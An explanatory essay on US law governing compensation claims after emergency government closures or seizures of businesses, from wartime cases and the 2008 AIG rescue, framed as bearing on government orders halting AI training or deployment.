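# Compensation claims after emergency government intervention, from the AIG rescue to halted AI systems

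## What a claim for compensation against the government must show

When a government seizes, closes or restricts a business in an emergency, the owners may later seek compensation. In the United States most such claims rest on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. A claimant can prove that officials broke the law and still receive nothing. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer American International Group (AIG) $85 billion to save it from bankruptcy, and demanded 79.9 per cent of the company in return. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims held that the bank had no legal authority to demand those shares, but awarded nothing to the shareholders, who had claimed more than $40 billion.

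The rules behind that result have little to do with banking and would apply equally to a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) that receives a halt order, meaning a government order to stop training a model or to stop offering it to some or all users. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Deployment comes next, when the developer uses the finished model or offers it to customers.

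### Why the government must agree to be sued

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Early claimants had to ask Congress for a private act in their favour. According to vLex's *Claims Court*, this became a burden, and in 1855 Congress set up a Court of Claims to hear money claims and recommend how to resolve them. In 1863 Congress let the court issue its own judgments.

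Congress gave a more general consent in the Tucker Act of 1887. The current text, *Claims against United States generally; actions involving Tennessee Valley Authority*, allows the Court of Federal Claims, the successor to the old court, to decide claims based on the Constitution, a federal statute, a regulation or a contract with the government. It also covers other damages claims "not sounding in tort", meaning those not based on a civil wrong such as negligence or assault. The court has sixteen active judgeships and hears claims only against the United States, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). Claims of up to $10,000 can go to a federal district court instead, so almost any claim by a sizeable business goes to the Court of Federal Claims. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit.

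In the Tucker Act, the government consents to be sued, but the Act does not itself give anyone a right to be paid. In *Ontario Power Generation Inc v. United States*, the Federal Circuit explained that a claimant who has paid nothing to the government must point to a provision of law that grants that right. The Takings Clause is such a provision. A statute that only limits what officials may do usually isn't, so an official can exceed those limits and cause a company large losses without giving it a claim for money on that ground alone.

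The old practice of petitioning Congress survives in a limited form. Either house can refer a bill to the chief judge of the Court of Federal Claims for a report, and Congress can still pay people whom the courts cannot help.

### Three routes, only two of which lead to money

An owner who claims payment for a taking accepts that the government was entitled to act, and complains only that it did not pay. When the government takes land for a road or a park, it normally starts the process itself and offers a price. After an emergency, the owner usually has to sue, which lawyers call inverse condemnation. The taking may be physical, where the government occupies or seizes the property or removes the owner's right to keep others out, or regulatory, where a rule leaves the property with its owner but restricts its use too far.

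The usual argument for making the public pay for lawful government action comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A shipbuilder defaulted on a contract for eleven navy boats, and the government took over ten unfinished hulls and the materials on hand. Suppliers whom the builder had never paid held liens under Maine law, which gave them the right to collect their money out of the boats. Once the boats belonged to the United States, sovereign immunity stopped the suppliers from enforcing those liens. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the government had taken the liens and owed the suppliers whatever they had been worth. He wrote that the Takings Clause is meant to keep government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that in fairness the public as a whole should bear.

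Lawyers often quote that sentence, but courts rarely decide a case on it alone. Black conceded in the same opinion that government often destroys property without "taking" it, and that courts have trouble drawing the line. He also relied on the fact that the government had destroyed the liens for its own advantage. Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by two colleagues, argued in dissent that the government had merely acquired some boats, that the suppliers' loss came from its immunity, and that an immunity the government must pay to use is not really an immunity. The fairness principle carries over to emergency closures, but the reasoning that won the case for the suppliers carries over only in part, because an agency that closes a business to protect the public does not acquire property as the government did in this case.

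The return of an illegal exaction starts from the opposite premise, that the government had no authority to make the demand and should give back what it got. In the standard case, as the Federal Circuit (2019) described it, the claimant has paid money to the government, "directly or in effect", in breach of the Constitution, a statute or a regulation. Tariffs supply a current example on a very large scale. The Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, by which time the government had collected $133 billion, according to Fortune (2026). (Importers pursue those refunds through the customs agency and the Court of International Trade, whose exclusive cases Congress kept out of the Tucker Act.)

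In the AIG case the U.S. Court of Federal Claims treated these two routes as mutually exclusive, because a taking requires an authorised act and an illegal exaction requires an unauthorised one. Claimants who cannot tell which they have suffered plead both. A landlord did this in the same court after a federal moratorium stopped her from evicting a tenant who was behind on rent. Owners of bump stocks (attachments that let a rifle fire faster) did it after a federal rule forced them to destroy or surrender the devices. In their case the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2025) dismissed the exaction claim and let the taking claim proceed, without yet deciding whether the government's act had been "authorised" in the relevant sense.

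An unlawful order that merely stops a business from operating can leave its owner without compensation. The Treasury holds no money to return, and the government can try to defeat the taking claim by arguing that nobody had authorised the order.

The remaining route is to ask an ordinary federal court to set the order aside. The usual basis for such a suit is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which Congress has consented to suits against the government for relief other than money damages. A business that wins may reopen, but it does not recover the income it lost while closed. The Court of Federal Claims can award compensation but generally does not issue injunctions or declarations, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). An owner who wants both to reopen and to be compensated will therefore generally need to go to both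 courts.

### Why suing for negligence usually fails

Officials may act carelessly in an emergency, but carelessness is a tort, and the Tucker Act does not cover tort claims. Congress consented to many tort suits in a separate statute, the Federal Tort Claims Act, but kept immunity for decisions in which an official exercises a "discretionary function". According to the Congressional Research Service, the purpose was to keep judges from "second-guessing" decisions based on social, economic or political policy. The exception applies even if the official abused the discretion.

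A recent Supreme Court case concerned the reach of the discretionary-function exception. In 2017 FBI agents, misled by a satellite navigation device, broke into the wrong house near Atlanta, set off a stun grenade and held a family at gunpoint. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) recounts that the family sued and lost in the lower courts, but the justices revived the suit in June 2025. They did not decide whether the exception covered the raid and sent that question back to the lower courts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued for a narrower exception that would protect only choices involving policy judgment, and doubted that the agents' choices qualified.

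That narrower reading would help a family whose door the agents broke down by mistake, but it would do little for a company that officials closed on purpose, because deciding whether a plant, a bank or a product is dangerous enough to shut down is among the clearest policy judgments officials make.

### Five questions, and a closed warehouse

Most disputes over compensation turn on five questions:

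1. Did the claimant have property?
2. Is the act chargeable to the government?
3. Was it the kind of act that the government must pay for?
4. What did the claimant lose?
5. Who may sue?

Suppose a federal agency suspects that a solvent in a warehouse is explosive and orders the company that owns the building to close it for a month. The solvent turns out to be harmless. The building would have rented for $40,000 that month.

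The building is property, and so is a tenant's lease. Courts have also recognized property in the suppliers' liens in *Armstrong* and the trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that a company had given regulators under a statutory promise of confidentiality. But an owner holds property subject to the restrictions that came with it. If the law already barred solvents from the site when the company bought it, an order enforcing that bar took nothing the company owned.

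If the agency instead publishes a warning and the company's insurer insists on the closure, the loss is the same, but it is hard to call it the government's act. An act can still be the government's even if no official enters the property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a state rule requiring farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a physical taking, although the organisers were private citizens. The difficult cases lie in between, where an owner agrees to the government's terms because refusing would be worse.

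The answer to the third question depends largely on what the agency does with the building. If it parks its own trucks inside, that is a physical taking, and it must pay however little space it uses. The Supreme Court has found a taking in cable equipment that filled about one and a half cubic feet on the outside of an apartment block. If the agency only orders the doors shut, the company loses the same month of use but has at most a regulatory taking. Courts then weigh the economic effect of the order, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's act. The government may also invoke the necessity defence, under which it can avoid paying compensation if it acted to avert an imminent public danger. If the agency had also charged an "inspection fee" that no law allowed, the company could seek that sum back as an illegal exaction, and the court would not need to weigh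 these factors.

The AIG shareholders failed to show a loss. Courts measure just compensation by what the owner lost, not by what the government gained. If the agency saved $90,000 by using the warehouse for its trucks, the company's claim is still for $40,000. The company must also show what its property would have been worth without the government's action (the but-for baseline). If a flood had been certain to close the building for half the month, the claim would shrink to about $20,000. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims found that without the government's loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless, so the shareholders had lost nothing.

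The leading modern authority for this rule, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), concerned very small sums. Washington State required lawyers and others who briefly held clients' money to pool deposits too small or too short-lived to earn net interest, and gave the pooled interest to a foundation that pays for legal help for the poor. One client had $90,521.29 in such an account for two days and put the interest at $4.96. The Court assumed that the state had taken the interest for public use but held that it owed the client nothing, because the client would have earned no net interest without the scheme. The majority drew on a 1926 opinion in which Justice Louis Brandeis refused payment to a railway under wartime control because, even if there had "technically" been a taking, the company had suffered no financial loss.

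Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed in *Brown* and would have measured compensation by the gross interest taken. The legal scholar Christopher Serkin (2004), in *Valuing Interest*, pointed out that courts had long valued takings by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay, and that the majority's net-harm rule differs from this. The two measures can produce very different amounts. If the company had no tenant for the warehouse and would have left it empty, the market value of a month's use is still $40,000, but the company's net harm is zero.

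The U.S. Supreme Court has not required either measure in every case. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), it called market value the default when government takes land for a public project, but refused to apply it to a home that a Michigan county had auctioned over $2,241.93 in unpaid tax. The county had assessed the house at $194,400, but it sold for $76,008. The Court used the auction price as the baseline, partly because owners can generally avoid a tax sale by paying, and partly because a duty to pay full market value might make such sales impractical. Two claimants with equally good proof of a taking can receive very different sums, depending on which baseline the court thinks is fair.

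Some real losses are not compensated. The Congressional Research Service describes the general rule that the government pays for the property it takes but not for the consequences of taking it, so a warehouse owner whose customers move elsewhere will often bear that loss. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is an exception. The government had seized a laundry during the Second World War, and the Court made it pay for the customers the business lost. The government also does not have to pay for value it created. A rancher whose land was worth more because it adjoined federal grazing land could not recover that extra value.

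The claimant must also be the party entitled to sue. The warehouse belongs to a company, so the claim does too. A shareholder whose shares fell during the closure has suffered a real loss, but only through the company, and can normally pursue it only by a derivative claim, brought on the company's behalf and for its benefit. The shareholder must usually ask the directors to sue first, and accept a refusal unless it was wrongful. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that the claim over the 79.9 per cent belonged exclusively to AIG, not its shareholders, and vacated the finding of illegality without reviewing whether it was right. The tariff refunds are similar in that they go to the importers that paid customs, not to the consumers who may have paid higher prices, as International Business Times UK reported in *Supreme Court Forces Trump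 to Return $166 Billion in Tariffs* (2026).

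## Up to 2008: fires, wars and businesses closed in emergencies

Between 1851 and 2008, American courts decided many claims by owners who had lost property or business in a fire, a war or a security scare. The results depended more on what officials had physically done than on how much the owner had lost. Owners usually recovered something when the government took over and used their property, but usually recovered nothing when it destroyed the property or only ordered them to stop using it.

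### Destroying some property to save the rest

The oldest rule, from judge-made common law, let anyone pull down a house to keep a fire from spreading, if the need was real, without owing the owner anything. Justice Noah Swayne restated it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowditch v. Boston*, which arose from the fire that swept the city in November 1872. The city's postmaster, a General Burt, blew up a building in the fire's path, part of which Charles Hall rented. Hall's estate later valued his goods and fixtures at $60,000 and his lease at $10,000.

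Massachusetts had softened the common law with a statute requiring a city to pay for a building that its officers demolished to stop a fire. In Boston, however, at least three fire engineers, including the chief if he was present, had to order the demolition jointly. The chief engineer had instead told named men, in written notes, to blow up buildings as they saw fit. Swayne found no proof that any three engineers had discussed Hall's building, so Hall's estate got nothing because the city's own officials had not followed the procedure.

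Later judges cite *Bowditch* in takings cases, but the Court decided it under Massachusetts law and called the subject "wholly beyond the sphere of Federal authority". The Court did not require states to pay just compensation until 1897. Whether an owner was paid after a nineteenth-century fire therefore depended largely on state legislation. In New York's fire of December 1835, the mayor ordered warehouses full of goods demolished. State law provided payment for the buildings but not the goods, as Graber and Whittington recount in *American Print Works v. Lawrence*.

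Even under a generous statute, courts had to decide what the owner had lost through the demolition. In 1844 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that if the building was already burning and could not be saved, the owner had lost it to the fire and the town owed nothing. But danger alone, "however imminent", did not defeat the claim, and neither did a spark in the roof that someone might easily have put out. This is an early use of the but-for baseline, which becomes important again in the arguments over the necessity defence.

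In wartime cases, the U.S. Supreme Court was at first much kinder to owners. *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851) concerned a New York merchant who had followed the American army into Mexico, trading with its permission. When he decided to go no further, the commander ordered Colonel Mitchell to force him to join an expedition against the city of Chihuahua, about 300 miles away. The army used his wagons and mules in battle and lost nearly all the mules. He had to leave his goods behind when the troops withdrew, and the Mexican authorities confiscated them. He sued Mitchell personally and won.

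The U.S. Supreme Court held that an officer could seize private property to keep it from the enemy or to use it for the public, but only if the danger was "immediate and impending" or the need too urgent to allow delay. Chief Justice Roger Taney added that an officer who acted in a real emergency would not be a wrongdoer, and so would be protected from a lawsuit. In his view the government would have to pay the owner in full, whereas the fire rule left the owner with the loss.

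The Court extended necessity well beyond fires in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to red cedars but ruins nearby apple trees, a major crop in Virginia. State law let officials order owners to cut down infected cedars near an orchard. The owners could keep the timber, but the state did not pay them for the value of the standing trees. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone reasoned that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property, since doing nothing would have sacrificed the orchards, and that it could constitutionally prefer the trees worth more to the public. Unlike firefighters, who must decide within minutes, the legislature had weighed the matter in advance. *Miller* is therefore a more far-reaching precedent than *Bowditch*, because it lets a state destroy property without payment as a considered policy.

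### The oil depots at Manila

The leading modern case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Caltex Philippines* (1952). Three oil companies owned terminals in the Pandacan district of Manila when Japan attacked in December 1941. The US Army put a control officer there on 12 December and took much of the oil for its own use. On 25 December it told the companies that it was requisitioning the depots and would handle any destruction. Caltex's representatives insisted on a receipt and got one in pencil. On the afternoon of 31 December, with Japanese troops entering the city, Army engineers burned the remaining oil and wrecked the plant.

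After the war the government paid for the oil and the transport equipment, including what it had destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The companies accepted that the Army had been entitled to destroy the terminals and asked only for their value. They won in the Court of Claims, but the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson relied on the fire rule and on an 1887 opinion about bridges that a retreating Union army had burned. He wrote that the owners would certainly have had no claim if the Army had waited until after its retreat to destroy the terminals, and he saw no reason to treat them better because the engineers had worked quickly. The companies cited *Mitchell v. Harmony*. Vinson conceded that its language gave them some support, but he limited that decision to cases where the Army wanted the property for its own use. The terminals,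 he wrote, were "destroyed, not appropriated for subsequent use".

Justice William O. Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black, who eight years later wrote the fairness principle into *Armstrong*. In the dissent, which Oregon State University reprints in *The Takings Clause*, Douglas observed that the Army had destroyed the terminals to help win the war, not because they were a nuisance. He argued that it had therefore put them to public use, just as if it had requisitioned food or animals. The government's own conduct supports his argument, because it had paid for oil that it burned and never used. This suggests that the officials who paid found the line between using and destroying property less obvious than the Court later did.

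### Objections to the necessity defence, and replies

Legal scholars have since criticized the rule in *Caltex*. Brian Angelo Lee, in *Emergency Takings* (2015), points out that it fits oddly with the rest of takings law. The government pays when it destroys property in ordinary times and when it commandeers property in an emergency, so it is hard to see why it should not pay when it destroys property in an emergency. Lee examines the usual justifications and finds that they do not support a general exemption.

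Derek Muller's *As Much Upon Tradition as Upon Principle* (2006) challenges the rule's historical basis. The common-law privilege protected a person who had pulled down a neighbour's house from a suit for damages. Muller argues that courts turned this defence to a tort claim into an exemption from a constitutional duty without giving a good reason. The old cases give his argument fair support. Swayne described a right that "every one" had, and said that whoever did the destroying was free from liability. Taney had said explicitly that the officer is not liable and the government must pay.

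Defenders of the rule have an old practical argument on their side. In *Respublica v. Sparhawk*, a Pennsylvania case of 1788 that Swayne cited, Chief Justice Thomas McKean told of a Lord Mayor of London who refused to pull down forty wooden houses in 1666 for fear of a lawsuit, and so let half the city burn. The story is a good reason to protect the mayor. It does much less for the city treasury, because a mayor who knows that the city will pay has little left to fear, and Massachusetts ran its fire service on that footing. (A mayor with a tight budget might still hesitate.)

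Another defence is that the property would have been lost anyway. Japanese troops would have captured the Manila terminals within hours, so the Army's engineers arguably cost the companies very little. That is a reason to pay little, or perhaps nothing in some cases, but courts can reach that result through the but-for baseline without a special exemption. An exemption also goes too far, because it denies payment to an owner whose building had a real chance of surviving, and the Massachusetts judges of 1844 thought such an owner should be paid.

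Vinson's broader point is harder to answer. The Fifth Amendment, he wrote, does not guarantee full compensation to everyone who suffers from war, and people whose houses are hit by stray shells have no constitutional claim. Why should an oil company have one? Douglas's answer is that the Army chose particular property and deliberately sacrificed it for everyone else. That seems right, though near a front line it may be difficult to tell a deliberate sacrifice from ordinary battle damage.

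The defence is most convincing when the property is the danger. An owner whose trees are infecting a neighbour's orchard has a weak claim to be paid for stopping the infection, and even Douglas treated nuisances as a separate case. The defence is least convincing when the property is harmless and officials want it destroyed or left idle for the benefit of others.

### Seizures that the government paid for

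While the Manila claims were pending, the Supreme Court decided two cases in which the government had taken over an operating business and later returned it. Both owners won some compensation, but the justices disagreed sharply about how much they were owed.

In November 1942 the Army took over a family-owned laundry in Omaha to do the washing for its personnel. It kept most of the 180 employees, retained one of the owners as manager, and stayed until March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded it rent of $70,000 a year, or $252,000 in all, and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear (*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1949).

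The company instead wanted to be compensated for the fall in the plant's market value between the day the Army arrived and the day it left. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, rejected this measure because a building can be worth as much after an occupation as before it, and the owner would then receive nothing for years of lost use. He held that the right measure was the rent the company could probably have obtained.

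The Court also had to decide whether the government owed the company for its lost customers. When the government buys out business premises for good, it does not normally pay for lost custom, on the theory that the owner can take the business elsewhere. Frankfurter reasoned that a temporary seizure rules out that option. The Army was renewing its occupation a year at a time, so a company that opened a second laundry might soon get the first one back, and it had no real choice but to wait. The government therefore had to pay what the use of those customer relationships would have been worth to a buyer during the occupation, and the Court sent the case back for evidence. Frankfurter suggested estimating the net income that the relationships would have contributed each year and discounting it to its value at the start of the occupation.

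He also warned that this would be hard to prove, because courts assume that a building has value but require solid evidence that a customer list has any. The government argued that Kimball's list had none. The company valued its physical plant at about $650,000 and had earned an average of about $39,375 a year, a return of 6 per cent, which might be no more than the plant alone should earn. The government's experts valued the plant at roughly $433,000 to $455,000, which raised the return to about 9 per cent, so more of the earnings could be attributed to the customer list. A higher valuation of the plant therefore weakened the company's claim for the list. Four dissenters thought that the government owed nothing for the list in any event, because the Army had never used it.

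The second case arose from a threatened coal strike. On 1 May 1943 the government took possession of most of the country's coal mines, including one owned by the Pewee Coal Company in Tennessee. It made mine officials agree to act as its agents, and required each mine to display an American flag and a sign reading "United States Property". By the time the government returned the mine in October, Pewee had an operating loss of $36,128.96. The Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, the part of the loss the court attributed to government operation, mostly higher labour costs under a War Labor Board decision.

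All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 1951 that the government had taken the mine. Five voted to uphold the small award, but for different reasons. Black, writing for four of them, treated the government as the owner of the business for those months. An owner keeps the profits and bears the losses, so it made no difference whether Pewee would have lost even more on its own. Justice Stanley Reed thought this rule dangerous because, in an emergency, the government might need railways and mines that had been losing money for years. He would pay only for losses that the seizure had added, and he voted for the $2,241.26 because the government had caused that expense without any legal or business need. The four dissenters applied much the same test as Reed but would have awarded nothing, because nobody had shown that Pewee could have reopened without making the same concessions,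 or what a continuing strike would have cost it.

Pewee won, but five of the nine justices measured its loss against what would have happened if the government had not intervened. Brandeis had taken the same approach to the wartime railway in 1926, and the AIG shareholders later lost under it. At the time, the money at stake in other claims attracted more attention. The government had often granted pay rises that seized companies had refused, and Time reported that the ruling exposed the government to claims worth millions of dollars.

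### The order that closed the gold mines

In 1942 the government ordered the gold-mining industry, a lawful business, to stop operating. It did not destroy or seize the mines; the owners kept possession, and the government took nothing for itself.

The United States was short of copper and other nonferrous metals, and of the machinery to mine them. Officials first gave gold mines the lowest priority for equipment, so by March 1942 the mines in the later lawsuits were running on what they already had. Then skilled miners became scarce, because the army was drafting them and other industries were paying more. The only large reserve of skilled miners was in the gold mines. On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board, the agency that controlled industrial supplies, issued Limitation Order L-208.

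The order required operators of "nonessential" gold mines to begin closing at once. After seven days they could break no new ore, and after sixty days they could only maintain the buildings, machinery and access tunnels. The order exempted small mines, allowed appeals for exceptional hardship and made wilful violation a crime. An amendment in November barred owners from selling certain machinery without permission. The preamble referred only to scarce materials, but the order's main purpose was to push miners into copper mining, because the government had no legal power to order civilian workers from one job to another. Few miners moved. The Board lifted the order on 30 June 1945, after nearly 33 months.

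A first lawsuit failed in 1950. In 1952 the government tried and failed to have a better-documented one dismissed, and Congress then passed a special act giving other mine owners a year to sue, although the usual time limit had expired. In 1956 six companies won *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States* in the U.S. Court of Claims. The judges accepted that the government could steer scarce supplies away from gold mines, but held that it had to pay for immobilising machinery and supplies the owners already had, because doing so temporarily deprived them of the right to use their mines. Three other companies lost because they could not show that they had enough equipment to keep going, so the order had not caused their loss.

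Judge Don Laramore, dissenting in the U.S. Court of Claims, argued that the President had power to regulate the mines, divert supplies from them or requisition them under strict conditions, but no power simply to close a business. On that view, the owners' claim might qualify as neither a taking nor an illegal exaction.

The government estimated that it could owe $30 million to $60 million in total, and the U.S. Supreme Court took the case. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), Justice Harold Burton wrote for the majority that the owners were due nothing. The government had never occupied the mines and had no use for the gold. It wanted the mines to stop using up workers and machines, and hoped that the owners' interest in profit and the miners' need for work would move both to better uses. Burton did not think it mattered that the order commanded the mines to close, since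 a ban on using scarce equipment would have closed them just as surely and nobody would have called that a taking.

The mine owners also said that the order was arbitrary. Burton found that officials had considered the matter carefully, even if the results were disappointing, and added in a footnote that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction. An injunction would have helped the owners only if it had come during the war. He concluded that temporary limits on a business were insignificant compared with the life and liberty that a great many people had lost in the war without compensation. Neither Black nor Douglas, who had sided with the oil companies six years earlier, dissented.

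Justice Frankfurter dissented on the narrow ground that the Court of Claims should first decide whether Congress had meant its special act to create a right to payment. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented on the main question. He wrote that L-208 was the only order of the Second World War that required a lawful and productive industry to shut down at severe cost. In his view, the owners had lost all use of their property, because a gold mine can only be used to mine gold. The government had wanted the mines to stand idle and release their workers, and it had got all of that.

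Harlan added that if officials had seized the mines and left them idle until the war ended, the government would almost certainly have had to pay under *Pewee Coal*. He saw no reason for the owners' rights to depend on whether someone had performed "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag". He also distinguished L-208 from the wartime controls that courts had upheld without payment. Price and rent controls applied nationwide and left businesses running, whereas L-208 singled out one small group of businesses and closed them. When Congress banned liquor sales after the First World War, it gave distillers more than seven months to sell their stock. As for Laramore's difficulty, Harlan thought that a possible lack of authority to take the mines did not excuse the government from paying for them.

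Harlan has the much stronger argument on form, because an owner locked out by a written order is no better off than one locked out by a soldier. Burton's reply about equipment has some force, since almost any shortage control will close somebody's business, and a government that had to pay each of them could hardly ration anything. But L-208 was aimed at one industry by name, and chiefly at its workforce, so it is a weak example of ordinary rationing. Harlan did not always side with claimants, and two years later he voted against paying the suppliers in *Armstrong*.

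Burton, writing for the majority, treated the closure as regulation that had not gone far enough to count as a taking. He did not rely on the necessity defence. The mines endangered nobody, and he cited *Caltex* only as one of several cases showing the Court's reluctance to order payment in wartime. An owner whose business is closed by an emergency order may therefore lose even if the government cannot show an imminent danger.

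### How courts now test a restriction

The idea that regulation can go "too far" dates from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1922 opinion in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon*. For the next half century, the Supreme Court decided case by case what counted as too far. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the Court tried to bring some order to the subject in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). It named three main factors, which a court would weigh if the owner of a closed warehouse sought compensation: the economic impact, the owner's investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action.

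The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of it, and the city's landmarks commission refused permission. The owners lost their claim because they could still run the station as they always had and earn a reasonable return. The Court considered the whole parcel and would not let them treat the air above the roof as a separate property that the city had wiped out. The opinion assigns no weights to the three factors and sets no threshold for any of them, so an owner cannot tell in advance how large a loss will be enough to require compensation. It cites *Central Eureka* for the point that whether the government must pay depends on the circumstances of each case.

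*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) set a firmer rule for extreme losses. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in 1986. Two years later the state banned building on them, and a trial court found that the ban had made them worthless. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, the government must pay, without any balancing of factors. No payment is due for uses that the state's property and nuisance law already forbade.

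Two details of the opinion matter to businesses. In a footnote, Scalia counted the rule in *Bowditch* among those existing limits on ownership, and described it as covering destruction to stop a fire or "other grave threats" to lives and property. The necessity defence can thus defeat even a total-loss claim. He also distinguished land from goods. Because states have always controlled commerce closely, he wrote, owners of personal property ought to know that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use is to be sold or made for sale. Lower courts have disagreed about how far *Lucas* applies to property other than land.

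Emergency closures are usually temporary, and the Court considered temporary bans in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had banned nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The landowners argued that they had lost all economic use of their land during that time, so *Lucas* applied.

The argument depends on the period over which a court measures the loss. If the warehouse that rents for $40,000 a month is worth $6 million, a month's closure takes 100 per cent of the property's value for that month, but only two-thirds of 1 per cent of its full value. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a majority of six, measured the loss against the full value. Land under a temporary ban keeps its value because buyers know that the ban will end, and a rule that treated each slice of time separately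 would turn every permit delay into a total taking. Courts assess such claims under the *Penn Central* factors. Stevens accepted that a freeze of more than a year might deserve special scepticism, but he declined to make that a rule.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the landowners had in practice lost the use of their land for nearly six years, which for them was no different from a government lease. Harlan had made the same argument about the gold mines, and the Court rejected it both times. The Tahoe freeze and the gold-mine order lasted almost the same time. Under the modern test the mine owners would still have found it hard to win, although Harlan's finding of total loss for nearly three years would have given them an argument.

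Owners occasionally win compensation. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit applied the *Penn Central* factors to a federal poultry quarantine and upheld payment to turkey breeders who could no longer sell eggs from their healthy flock.

### Businesses closed for security

The Federal Circuit rejected the claims of three firms that had lost their business to security measures. In each case it held that what the firm had lost was not property, or that the government had not taken it, so the court never properly weighed those factors.

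Mitchell Arms held federal permits to import semi-automatic rifles. In 1989, after a gunman with such a rifle killed five children at a school in Stockton, California, the firearms bureau suspended the permits and then revoked them. The company still owned the rifles and could sell them abroad, but it had lost the chance to sell them in the United States. In *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993), the court held that this chance had come entirely from the permits. A company that enters a heavily regulated trade by relying on a revocable permit has no property right in keeping that permit. Under this reasoning, businesses have weaker property rights in markets that the government controls more completely.

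Air Pegasus leased and ran a heliport in Washington. After the attacks of September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration closed the surrounding airspace to almost all the helicopters that used the heliport. The company kept its lease and landing pads, but they had little value without that traffic. In *Air Pegasus of D.C., Inc. v. United States* (2005), the court rejected its claim for compensation. It reasoned that the restriction applied to pilots and aircraft, that nobody has a property right to fly through public airspace, and that Air Pegasus had suffered only because its customers could no longer come. A rule that closed the heliport itself would at least have raised the question of a regulatory taking. This leaves a considerable gap in owners' protection, since officials can often achieve the same result by restricting a firm's customers.

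Huntleigh USA screened passengers at airports under contracts with airlines. In November 2001 Congress gave that job to a new federal agency, which took over during the following year. Despite the apparent resemblance to Omaha, where the government stepped in and ran the business, the court held in *Huntleigh USA Corp. v. United States* (2008) that the government had not taken the company's contracts. It had made them pointless, because the airlines no longer needed anyone to do the work. The court drew on a 1923 decision, *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States*, in which the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output and a customer had lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court said in that case that frustrating a contract is different from appropriating it.

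The contrast with *Kimball Laundry* is uncomfortable. The Army had to pay for whatever value Kimball's customers had, though it never served them, because it had occupied the plant and left the company with nowhere to work. The new screening agency served the same passengers as Huntleigh had, but it owed nothing for the lost business because it did not need to take Huntleigh's contracts to screen them.

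## 2008 to 2015: the AIG rescue and a ruling of unlawful terms without damages

In the wartime cases, officials had closed or seized businesses against their owners' will. AIG, however, asked the government for help in September 2008, and its directors voted to accept the terms. The shareholders who later sued therefore had to explain how the government could owe them money after saving their company.

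### Five days in September

AIG owned profitable insurance companies around the world. Its trouble came from two other activities. One subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on debts, and many of the debts it covered depended on American mortgages. As those mortgages lost value, AIG had to give the swap buyers cash as collateral. AIG also lent out securities for cash and had put most of that cash into risky mortgage investments. The borrowers could return the securities and demand their cash back within days, but the investments took about five years on average to mature.

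Thomas Wheeler (2015), who tried the shareholders' lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims, reconstructed what happened next in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*. On Friday 12 September, AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, told Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that AIG urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By Sunday the estimate was $45 billion, and by Monday it was at least $75 billion. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, and AIG's trading partners began to withhold payments. Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan worked through the night to arrange a private loan but failed, mainly because bankers thought AIG needed tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth.

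Geithner, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke concluded that an AIG bankruptcy would be catastrophic. On Tuesday 16 September the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors approved a loan of up to $85 billion under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency loans to firms that cannot borrow elsewhere. AIG would pay 12 per cent interest plus fees and give up 79.9 per cent of its equity, which the government would keep even after AIG repaid the loan. Officials kept the stake below 80 per cent because a larger one would probably have put AIG's debts on the Federal Reserve's books.

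That afternoon Geithner told Willumstad that he would lose his job and that the directors had about two hours to agree, with nothing open to negotiation. The directors met at about five o'clock, took advice from three law firms, and voted eleven to one to accept. According to the minutes, which Chief Judge Prost (2017) quoted on appeal in *Starr International Company v. US*, all but one director thought the loan was better than bankruptcy "despite the unfavorable terms". Edward Liddy, a retired insurance executive whom the Treasury had found within three hours, took over as chief executive.

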